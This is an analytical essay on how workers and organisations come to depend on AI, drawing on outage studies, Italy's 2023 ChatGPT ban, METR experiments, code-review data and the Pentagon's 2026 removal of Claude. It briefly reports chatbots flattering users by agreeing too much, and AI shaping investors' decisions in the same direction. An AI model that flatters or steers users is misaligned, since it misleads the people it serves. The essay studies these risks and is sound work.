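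There is some evidence that people defer to AI at work. In a July 2026 survey of 299 employees at UK organisations that had formally introduced AI tools, most felt confident in AI's output after a brief review. Daily users were the most likely to report this confidence, as well as deferring to AI and struggling to work without it. The survey's author cautions that these are self-reports from a single point in time, that nobody tested whether the employees' abilities had declined, and that some tasks may need only a brief review.

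These findings fall far short of showing a loss of collective control. Most of the deference in *Who's in Charge?* concerns private life, and a woman who lets Claude write her love letters can still decide for herself how to vote. People have also always deferred to doctors, priests and newspapers without society losing the ability to change course.

The chatbot's most common fault in that study was agreeing with users too much. A chatbot that flatters its users pushes them in different directions. That may make it harder for them to agree on facts, but it does not give the chatbot or its maker control over what they decide.

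The process Kulveit and colleagues describe does not require people to defer to chatbots either. Employers could stop needing workers even if those workers had never asked a chatbot for advice, and *Who's in Charge?* accepts that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without individual disempowerment.

Deference matters much more when the person deferring makes decisions for others. An official who approves 10,000 benefit claims on an AI system's recommendation has handed over more public power than 10,000 people who ask Claude what to wear on a date. *Who's in Charge?* covers only consumer accounts, so it would miss most of what that official does at work. It cites an analysis suggesting that British MPs use chatbots to help write their speeches, but that isn't necessarily deference, because an MP can believe everything in a speech that AI drafted.

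## What outages and bans reveal about dependence

The most direct way to test whether an official depends on an AI system is to switch it off for a week and see how many benefit claims she decides correctly without it, but few ministries would agree to that. Researchers have instead studied how people work when AI suddenly becomes unavailable, using unplanned chatbot outages and Italy's 2023 ban, when the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for four weeks.

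### Why sudden loss is a good test, and where it falls short

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can mislead because the two groups differ in other ways. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who adopt a tool may be more skilled, more motivated or working on more demanding projects, and that they adopt it at different times. A sudden loss of access, by contrast, affects all users at once, whatever their reasons for using the tool.

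An outage also comes at a time its users did not choose. If Tom's firm practised closing its books without AI, it would probably pick a quiet week in the middle of the month, whereas an outage could come on the last day. The timing is unrelated to Tom's own workload, though it is not perfectly random, since a service may fail because too many people are using it at once.

The main weakness of this test is that people can postpone work, so a loss of access reveals dependence only if it lasts longer than the work can wait. If the tool is down for two hours, Ruth and Tom can both go to lunch, and nobody learns that only one of them could have kept working without it. Even an outage of 34 hours, like the one described in Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It*, is short enough for a lot of office work to be put off.

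A fall in output doesn't prove dependence or lost skill either, since even Ruth would be slower without her tool.

### Share trading when ChatGPT was down

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading in US shares fell significantly during eight major ChatGPT outages. The outages occurred during trading hours between February and August 2023 and lasted between 18 minutes and four hours. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because two articles from the researchers' university in Singapore give different figures for the same outages. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* puts it at roughly 10% of average trading volume, while Lee's later *Accounting for AI in the stock market* puts it at roughly 6%.

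Trading is busier at some times of day than at others, so a simple comparison with the daily average could give a false result. The eight outages happened on different days and at different times, so normal daily variation is unlikely to explain the finding. The researchers also checked the news for other services that had failed at the same time.

Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) covers 21 outages in 2023 and 2024. It compares trading in each share during every five-minute interval with trading in the same share at the same time on the five previous trading days. During the outages, individual investors' trading fell by 5.6% in volume and 6.3% in number of trades. The result held when days with important company or government news were excluded, and a placebo test found no significant effect.

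In the earlier study, trading did not drop until about half an hour into an outage, and it dropped more for companies that had just released news. Investors were probably using ChatGPT to digest information, since they could still place orders without it. Some may have been unable to analyse a company's results on their own, while others may have preferred to wait an hour or two. Trading volume would fall in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

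The two studies also disagree about whether the market was better off. Both found that prices moved less during outages. Cheng, Lin and Zhao take this as a sign that fewer well-informed people were trading, and they found that AI-assisted trading makes share prices more informative in the long run. Xiaoxue He thinks ChatGPT leads individual investors to overreact in the same direction. During outages, the market-wide part of volatility fell by 27.5%, while the company-specific part fell by 12.1%. This is some evidence that a shared chatbot can push many people's decisions the same way, although the study had no data on what anyone asked ChatGPT or how any individual traded.

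WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) similarly reports that after ChatGPT's release, individual investors' trades began to follow the sentiment an AI model would assign to the news, but stopped doing so during outages.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

OpenAI disabled ChatGPT in Italy on 31 March 2023, after the data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data, and restored it on 28 April. Two teams used the ban to study software developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

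*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares developers in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain, more than 36,000 in all, over the four working days before and after Italy's ChatGPT ban began. Overall output did not change significantly, though Italians closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce anything on the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes over the four days.

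One possible reason is that ChatGPT was often wrong. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect. Beginners may have lost time on mistakes they could not spot. ChatGPT may also have distracted them. The benefit shrank within days, perhaps because people found ways around the ban. Italians searched much more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location.

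Bonabi and colleagues followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. Italian developers' output fell by 6.4% during the ban. It fell by 15.2% among the quarter who had joined GitHub most recently, and did not change significantly among more experienced developers. Developers also took up 8.4% fewer programming languages that were new to them, though the evidence for that is weaker.

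The study also reports that the newest developers had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, even though they had ChatGPT back. But it found no significant difference between any group's output in those weeks and its level before the ban, so the slow recovery could be due to chance.

Bonabi and colleagues' weekly figures don't fit their suggestion that the earlier study by Kreitmeir and Raschky missed the harm because it covered only a few days. Their first week of the ban includes all four days that study covered, and they already find a fall of about 8% in that week. The fall was smaller and not statistically significant in the next two weeks, then returned in the fourth. The disagreement more likely comes from the choice of comparison countries, the measures of output, or the definition of a beginner. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted anyone who had joined GitHub since 2017 as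 less experienced. That group made up about half of their sample and included people with six years on the site.

The teams even disagree about which alternatives Italians had. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues say neither was available in Europe until later. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, kept working. If many people switched to Copilot or used a VPN, both studies would underestimate the effect of losing AI altogether.

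Both results are averages over everyone, including developers who had never used ChatGPT. If only a fifth of Italian developers used it (an invented figure), a 6.4% fall overall would mean a 32% fall among users. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), a study of financial analysts, comes closer to isolating the people affected. It found that the ban made analysts' forecasts less accurate, and that its negative effects were stronger among those whose earlier reports showed signs of AI use.

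We can't infer much from this about what a ban would do today. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy blocked it, which is hardly long enough for people to lose their programming skills or for companies to stop hiring programmers. The models were also much weaker then, so beginners might not benefit from losing access now. At companies where AI now writes all the code, the fall could be far larger than 6.4%. It could also be smaller if only one product disappeared, because people now have good alternatives. Cheng makes this point about investors in Lee's article. The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the simultaneous outages of September 2026 would be more relevant cases to study.

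### Four days without AI

Outages show how much people produce but little about how they cope. The South Korean experiment in which ten people gave up large language models for four working days offers more detail. Oh and colleagues used a questionnaire about dependence on these models to choose participants, then collected 200 diary entries and interviewed everyone afterwards.

Besides putting work off, participants lowered their standards. Several decided that polishing a text or tracking down a fact was no longer worth the effort. They were also reluctant to ask other people for help. One feared being thought a "finger princess", Korean slang for someone who asks others questions she could easily look up. Yet some of those who did ask found people more helpful than AI.

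Participants also liked some things about working without AI. They understood their work better because they had to construct the reasoning themselves, and they felt that the results belonged to them. With less time for each task, they had to decide which ones mattered, and some noticed that they had been giving AI the work that defined their profession. Not all of them wanted to take it back. One computer science student concluded that, as a researcher, she did not need to invest in learning to code.

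These benefits suggest that a drop in output overstates the loss, since people may get something in return that output figures don't measure. But only ten people reported them, and they knew the experiment would end on the fourth day. After a month, a clearer understanding might not seem worth the extra hours.

All ten said that using AI had held back their skills, and a junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Oh and colleagues, however, see the disruption as a sign that people have organised their work around instant help, not as proof of lost skill. Someone who has planned her day around getting an answer in two minutes will run late without it, even if her skills are intact.

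### When people refuse to work without AI

METR, the organisation whose estimate changed the AI Futures Project's forecast, has found it increasingly hard to study people working without AI. In an early 2025 experiment, it let experienced programmers choose tasks from their own open-source projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

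METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable. More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they were not submitting some tasks for the same reason. One completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

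METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Before allowing for the refusals, then, the data are compatible with AI making no difference. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger than these estimates.

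Refusals to work without AI can hide its benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Five would take her ten hours each by hand and nine with AI, and the other five would take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. AI would reduce her total from 150 hours to 55, a saving of 63%. If she is unwilling to do the second kind by hand and submits only the first kind, the experiment will show a saving of 10%. METR believes that refusals affected only a minority of developers and tasks, so its results are probably less distorted than in this example.

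Refusals distort the measurement of dependence in the same way. The people who would struggle most without AI decline to take part, and those who remain seem to cope well. The undergraduate in the diary study, for example, would have declined in a week when they had coding to do.

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, concludes that developers are now so reliant on AI that they won't work without it. "Won't" is the right word, because two of METR's participants were, by their own accounts, still able to work without AI but reluctant to. One said he avoided submitting jobs that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Another compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

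Offering more money is one way to tell whether people are unwilling or unable to work without AI. Ruth might refuse to close the books by hand for £100 but agree for £500, while Tom could not do it at any price. METR had cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it thinks this contributed to the refusals, though mainly it blames higher expectations of AI. If the old rate had brought most people back, they would have been unwilling rather than unable.

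Unwillingness to work without AI can still matter a lot. People who avoid a task for years may eventually lose the ability to do it. A firm can also be unable to meet its commitments without AI even if each employee can do the work unaided. If it has promised customers a two-hour job and hired just enough staff to deliver it, it can't keep that promise when the AI fails and the same job takes each employee 20 hours.

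### What a better test would look like

Researchers can randomly choose who loses access to AI, at least for a few minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people in the United States a series of fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which could give them the answers. The researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems, which everyone worked on alone. In the first experiment, people who had lost the AI solved 57% of these problems, compared with 74% for people who had never had it. They also skipped more, 20% compared with 11%.

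Counting skipped problems separately from wrong answers helps to distinguish unwillingness from inability. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so skipping a problem mostly meant that they did not want to try. Extra skipping accounted for 9 points of the 17-point gap in problems solved and extra wrong answers for the other 8, so perhaps half of the apparent loss of ability was actually reduced effort.

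The first experiment shows that selection can exaggerate an effect as well as hide one. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to exclude people who could not do fractions, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. The rule removed about a quarter of the group without AI and hardly anyone from the group with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, tested everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

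The session took about 15 minutes, so it is weak evidence about people who have used AI at work for years. The group without AI had just practised on 11 similar problems, which may explain much of its lead. Nobody checked whether the AI group caught up after a few more problems.

A good test today would have to last much longer. For accountants, it should cover at least one month-end, and preferably two or three, so that nobody could wait for the AI to come back. It should also block every comparable AI tool, because people who lose only ChatGPT can switch to Claude. According to LeCompte, a March 2026 paper on share trading by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic already distinguishes outages at one AI provider from outages at several.

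The researchers would randomly choose when each team loses AI and compare that team with those that still have it. METR has considered assigning whole developers, instead of single tasks, to work with or without AI. That would stop people from holding back tasks they dread doing without AI, but more of them might refuse to take part. To limit this, a firm could ask everyone to agree before the random assignment, pay them well, and record who still refuses and what would change their minds. It should also set the tasks itself and have someone grade the results without knowing who used AI.

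Most importantly, the researchers should keep measuring after the first bad week. The speed of recovery would help show whether Tom's colleagues had lost a habit or a skill, and it would replace the invented reversal times used so far with a measured one.

Hospitals and payment systems cannot run such a test on live work for months. They could have some staff redo a sample of past cases without AI, at no risk to patients or customers. But those staff would have no real deadline and would not feel the pressure that builds when a whole department loses its tools at once. A deliberate removal, such as the Pentagon's removal of Claude, is closer to real conditions. However, an organisation that plans a removal can prepare, so it may look less dependent than it would in a sudden outage.

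## How organisations come to depend on AI, and what it takes to replace it

An organisation can come to depend on AI even if none of its employees forgets how to work without it. This happens if it loses the people who know the old way of working, or takes on more work than its staff could do by hand. Both usually happen gradually, and managers may have a good reason for each decision.

### How a firm loses its old process

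Suppose that, some years before it hires Tom, his firm has six accountants who each process 1,000 invoices a month by hand. It buys an AI tool, but little changes in the first year. If the tool failed, the accountants would go back to their spreadsheets the same afternoon.

Then the firm rebuilds its work around the tool. It asks suppliers to send invoices in a format that only the tool can read. The board holds its monthly meeting earlier because the books now close in two days instead of eight. Nobody updates the written procedure for doing the job by hand. Over the next few years, four of the six accountants retire or leave, and the firm hires only Tom, where it would once have hired four trainees. Meanwhile, it buys a competitor, and the tool easily handles 18,000 invoices a month.

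Only two people at the firm can now do the work by hand. At their old speed they would process 2,000 invoices a month, a ninth of the total. Even if all four former colleagues came back, the six of them could process only a third. Reversing the staff cuts would therefore not let the firm return to the old process, because it has never employed enough accountants to do its present work without AI.

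The share of a job that an organisation could do without AI is *n* × *m* / *W*, where *n* is the number of people who can still do the job by hand, *m* is the number of units each of them can do a month, and *W* is the number of units the organisation has to do a month. Departures and reduced hiring lower *n*, and lack of practice may lower *m*. Growth raises *W*, and is the easiest change to overlook because people see it as a success.

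A low share is not always a disaster. Tom's firm might survive a month of paying only its 2,000 most urgent invoices. The steps can also come in a different order or stop halfway. A firm may cut its trainee programme before the tool works well, or keep all its accountants and grow anyway.

### Whether firms hire fewer juniors

Job prospects for young people seem to be worsening in some occupations where AI can do the work, though researchers disagree about whether AI is the cause. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a large US payroll company. They estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

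Critics point out that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they left out technology firms and when they allowed for changes affecting whole firms, which answers part of the objection. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the US workforce had not changed much faster since ChatGPT's release than during earlier waves of new technology. Both findings could be right, because young people in a few occupations are too small a group to change the national mix much.

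A job counts as "exposed" in this research if AI could do much of it, whether or not the employer uses AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, tried to measure adoption more directly by identifying firms that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into their work. Junior employment at those firms fell compared with other firms, mainly because they hired fewer juniors rather than dismissed more. Tom's firm shrank its accounting team in the same way. But few firms place such advertisements, and those that do may have had other reasons to hire fewer juniors.

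Some firms have found that they cut too many jobs. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The staff's union said calls were rising and team leaders were having to answer phones. The following month the bank admitted that it still needed the jobs and let the staff keep them.

In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people again, although it kept the assistant.

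These reversals were fairly easy. The Australian staff had not yet left, and Klarna could train new agents within weeks. A firm that had stopped training tax specialists five years earlier would need much longer to reverse course. Both companies also noticed the problem quickly, because customers complain about poor phone service. An accounting team that could no longer work by hand would draw fewer complaints, so the problem could go unnoticed for longer.

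### When output outgrows the people

The growth of *W* is easier to document than the fall in *n*. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that its engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The officer measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are merged. The company gave the researchers its records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

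The company reached the target after ten months. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The changes were also larger, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces.

It is less clear how much of the doubling AI caused. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. They attribute a 1.46-fold increase to developers' own adoption and use of AI. The rest of the increase came for everyone at once in early 2026. Better models might explain it, but so might anything else that changed across the company at the time.

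As a rough estimate from these figures, losing AI would cut the company's output per developer by about half if AI caused the whole increase, or by about a third if it caused only the 1.46-fold part. Both estimates assume that developers could still work as they did in early 2025. Some of them were already using AI then, so the real fall might be larger. Even so, such a fall would not necessarily mean the company was dependent on AI. Releasing new features at half the speed might disappoint its customers, but it would still have a working product.

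The change in how the company checked its code may be harder to undo. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers filled the gap, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

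To return to the old standard at the new volume, people would have to comment on nearly twice as many changes as they do now, in code they know less well. Reviewers learn how a part of the system works by reading their colleagues' changes, and the company now has many more changes that only the author has read. If an AI tool wrote most of a change, even the author may not know it well, as the quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggest.

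So far this has done no visible damage. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers are good enough. But these measures would miss slower problems, such as code that works today but nobody will understand when it needs changing in three years.

This company resembles Tom's firm only in part. Total pull requests grew faster than pull requests per developer, which implies that the number of people contributing code rose by roughly half. Juniors did not gain significantly less from AI than senior engineers. So the company became more reliant on AI while it had more people who could write code. He and colleagues consider the company close to a best case for AI because it had unlimited tool budgets and plenty of new code, where the gains were largest.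 Other firms will probably see smaller increases in output.

Evidence from elsewhere on human review is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and this rate hardly changed over the study. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Review rates were lowest for contributors classed as "fleet operators", a term that suggests people running many AI agents at once. Their rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. So the decline in review may so far be concentrated among the heaviest users of AI.

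### How far AI still needs people

If AI could do the work by itself, firms would have little reason to keep anyone who understood it. Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, still seems some way from that point. AI made 91.3% of the lab's code changes in September 2026, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on the lab's internal figures. But only 11.9% of pull requests were "fully autonomous". For the other 88.1%, people had to set the direction, correct the AI repeatedly or rewrite important parts.

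This is good evidence that AI companies are not about to dismiss nearly all their staff. They need people who know enough to notice when the AI has gone wrong, so they will keep employing and training at least some of them.

The figure is less reassuring about people's dependence on AI. DeepMind counts a pull request as autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction, so a programmer who typed three short requests and wrote no code would fall within the 88% that don't count as autonomous. She might be unable to write the change without AI, even if AI couldn't have written it without her. The figure shows that AI depends on people, but to find out whether people depend on AI, DeepMind would have to see how many of those changes its programmers could write by hand, and how long they would take.

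The 88% may not last either. DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in November that AI systems helping to build their successors had become a major factor in the lab's progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). At OpenAI, agents now complete without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). But they fail three quarters of complex programming tasks in one specialised area, and OpenAI says humans remain central to AI development.

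### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense had to remove Claude, an AI model that its staff used every day. Claude had run on the department's classified networks since July 2025. It was part of the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the contractor Palantir that supplies intelligence analysis and helps the military choose targets.

The US military could process five times as many targets a day with language models in the system, according to GZERO Media's *The Anthropic-Pentagon fallout, explained* (2026). If so, *W* could have grown fivefold in months, whereas at Tom's firm it took years to triple. Without a language model, the same staff would process only a fifth as many targets a day.

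Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. In mid-February a senior official who was already considering a complete break told Axios that "there'll have to be an orderly replacement" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). When the talks failed at the end of the month, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk, which extended the ban to the Pentagon's contractors.

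Until shortly before the order, Claude was the only AI model approved for classified work. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the Pentagon's leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realised how dependent they might be on a single supplier with no alternative (Fortune, 2026). The six months the Pentagon received to switch are a sign of that dependence, since it would not have needed them if it could have switched overnight.

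The military reportedly kept using Claude in operations against Iran after the order (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). The phase-out period allowed continued use, so this did not necessarily break the order. But it means the government was relying in a war on a supplier it had declared a security risk.

#### What made it hard to remove

Stone, Alper and Satter of Reuters give the fullest account of the removal's early stages, in a story that appeared in Air Force Times. They interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors, many of whom spoke anonymously, and found several obstacles.

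Security approval was one obstacle. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system for classified or military networks could take 12 to 18 months. That is at least twice as long as the deadline allowed. In Scientific American, an expert named Kahn describes software changes at the Pentagon as "excruciating" and says even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

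The software built on top of Claude was another obstacle. Maven used prompts and automated workflows that people had created with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its own product as well as switch to a new model. Developers elsewhere in the department could lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. The Pentagon also ordered its contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic, which suggests it did not already know.

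People had adapted to Claude too. Scientific American notes that each AI model fails in its own way, and operators who have used one for months learn its typical failures. An analyst who has learned when to distrust Claude has to learn this again for ChatGPT. No contract or inventory would list this relearning as part of the switch, and it may matter most in the first weeks, when people are most likely to miss the new model's mistakes.

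Many staff did not want to switch. One contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model available and that Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

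In some cases staff went back to working by hand. An official told Reuters that they were using tools such as Microsoft Excel for jobs Claude had done, including searching large datasets. The department could therefore still do some of this work without Claude. Nobody has published figures on how much slower this was, how many mistakes staff made or how much work they left undone, which would have been the most useful facts from the episode.

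#### How long it took

Some parts of the military moved quickly. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel said the Marines would not be using Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). But in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

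On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On that timetable, the removal would end about seven months after the president's order and a few weeks after the original deadline.

Michael also said that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago", but he gave no exact date. The date matters because Maven was probably among the hardest systems to convert. If Palantir managed it by early summer, other organisations could hope to replace a deeply embedded model in three or four months.

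Michael did not explain what the 90% figure counted, and moving 90% of workloads could take much less than 90% of the effort if the department moved the easy ones first. The Russian news site BFM.ru had already reported on 26 August, in *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*, that the Pentagon had removed 90% of Anthropic's products, so either the last tenth was going slowly or officials were repeating a round number.

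Even so, the removal went faster than the estimate of 12 to 18 months. Saunders was describing how long certification could take in general, and a department under orders from the president may be able to hurry its own approvals. Outsiders cannot tell whether the usual delays were mostly unnecessary or whether officials accepted risks they would normally have spent longer checking.

Michael called the change "great" and said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He had helped lead the dispute, so he had a strong motive to praise the change. But the contractors who praised Claude in the spring also had a stake, since they would have to do the work of replacing it. The rival models had also improved since then.

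Staff who delayed in the hope of a settlement have so far not seen one. On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the ban (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October, a bipartisan group of former officials asked the court to reconsider, according to Vincent's later DefenseScoop article (2026).

### What the Pentagon did not have to give up

During a war, the Pentagon's leaders ordered staff to give up a tool that many considered the best available, and most of the work had moved within about six months. The leaders' willingness does not fit the wider argument's third premise, that people in charge become unwilling to stop AI as they come to depend on it. People lower down were reluctant, which slowed the removal but did not prevent it. One official told Air Force Times that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over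 this". Decision-makers' personal interests (*V*), which counted against stopping in the earlier calculation, counted in favour of it at the Pentagon, because the leaders had publicly committed themselves to the break and their subordinates feared for their jobs.

But the leaders only had to stop using Claude. They could replace it with ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, and nobody asked them to run Maven for six months without a language model. The case shows that a very large organisation can end its dependence on one AI supplier in about seven months, at a cost that nobody has published. Apart from the few staff who went back to Excel, there is very little evidence here of how long the same organisation would take to stop using AI altogether.

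That second kind of dependence may have grown during the removal. Michael concluded that the mistake had been to rely on a single model, and the department now uses several. Like Tom's firm with its three suppliers, it therefore has less reason to keep staff practised at working without AI. One official told Vincent that staff could no longer bring him a piece of work unless they had run it through AI at least once. He wanted to make them learn a new skill and may well succeed. But if he never asks for work done without AI, he will have no way to tell when they can no longer work without it.

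Some Pentagon staff rely on AI less. Another official said he could do in 20 minutes at home, with his own Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems. The department's general-purpose AI platform, GenAI.mil, did not let him build agents or connect AI to his inbox. He was complaining, but staff who still do much of their work without AI are also keeping their skills in practice.

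The Pentagon's dependence on Claude was also recent. The model had been on classified networks for about eight months when the order came, so most of the analysts who had worked without it were presumably still in their jobs. The department had rebuilt its workflows and increased its output, but it had hardly had time to stop training new analysts in the old methods. The accounting firm that dropped its asset software after seven years still had experienced staff who could relearn the job. An organisation that tried to remove AI after 15 years might first have to find someone who could teach its staff to work without it.

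## Shared suppliers and foreign control over access

Like Tom's firm, the Pentagon now uses several AI suppliers so that losing one matters less. This works only if the suppliers are unlikely to fail at the same time. They could fail together if they rent the same computers, if customers leaving a failed supplier overload the others, or if one government has authority over all of them.

### The layers beneath an AI service

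When Tom closes the books, his accounting tool sends his invoices to a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The model runs in data centres that often belong to another company, a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. The data centres use specialised chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, including those that Nvidia and Google design.

How soon a failure affects Tom depends on which of these layers it hits. If the cloud goes down, his tool stops within minutes. If TSMC stopped production, the chips already in the data centres would keep running, and for months Tom might notice nothing except higher prices.

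Customers often cannot tell which model underlies the product they buy. Anysphere, the American company that sells the popular coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer recognised the base model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A customer who used Composer 2 and kept Moonshot's own model as a backup would have relied on the same base model through both suppliers.

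Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. Suppose that three companies sell models to accounting firms and have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market. The index is:

50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally large suppliers that would produce the same score, here about 2.6. If all three companies rent their computers from a single cloud provider, the index at the cloud layer is 10,000 and the number of suppliers is one, which an accounting firm would miss if it looked only at models.

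A shared supplier can make simultaneous failures at model companies much more common. Suppose each of three companies has a fault of its own on one day in 100, and these faults are independent. All three would fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If they share a cloud that fails on one day in 1,000, they will all fail together roughly every three years. Adding a fourth company on the same cloud would hardly change that.

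The index measures market shares but not how easily customers can switch suppliers. It also counts each company as using one cloud, although Anthropic spreads its work over several. Using several clouds helps only if the remaining data centres have enough spare capacity to take over, which is doubtful when computing power is scarce. Firms can also be exposed even when the index is low. If a thousand accounting firms each rely on one of ten equally large suppliers, the index is only 1,000, but each firm still has to stop work when its supplier does.

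Still, correlated failure, in which many users fail at once because they share a supplier or an underlying service, is worse for society than the same number of separate failures. If only Tom's firm lost its AI at the end of the month, it could hire a few experienced accountants or send the work to a competitor. If every firm lost AI on the same day, they would all try to hire Ruth. A firm that estimates its reversal time from how quickly it could hire replacements will underestimate it if its competitors are relying on the same people.

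### ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on 3 September 2026

Three of the best-known AI services failed at about the same time on the morning of 3 September. The first report came at 6:23 Pacific Time, when Anthropic confirmed errors in several Claude models, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Grok, made by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), went down at about 6:30 and stayed down for three and a half hours. At about 7:43, some users lost access to ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. OpenAI introduced a fix at about 8:17 but later recorded a second period of errors, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). All three companies reported recovery by shortly after 10.

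Nobody has established a common cause. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud failures that day, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for much of the internet, told ITPro its services were working normally. OpenAI blamed a routing error. Anthropic mentioned only an "infrastructure issue". Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI said its Memphis data centre had failed and apologised to its unnamed "impacted compute partners".

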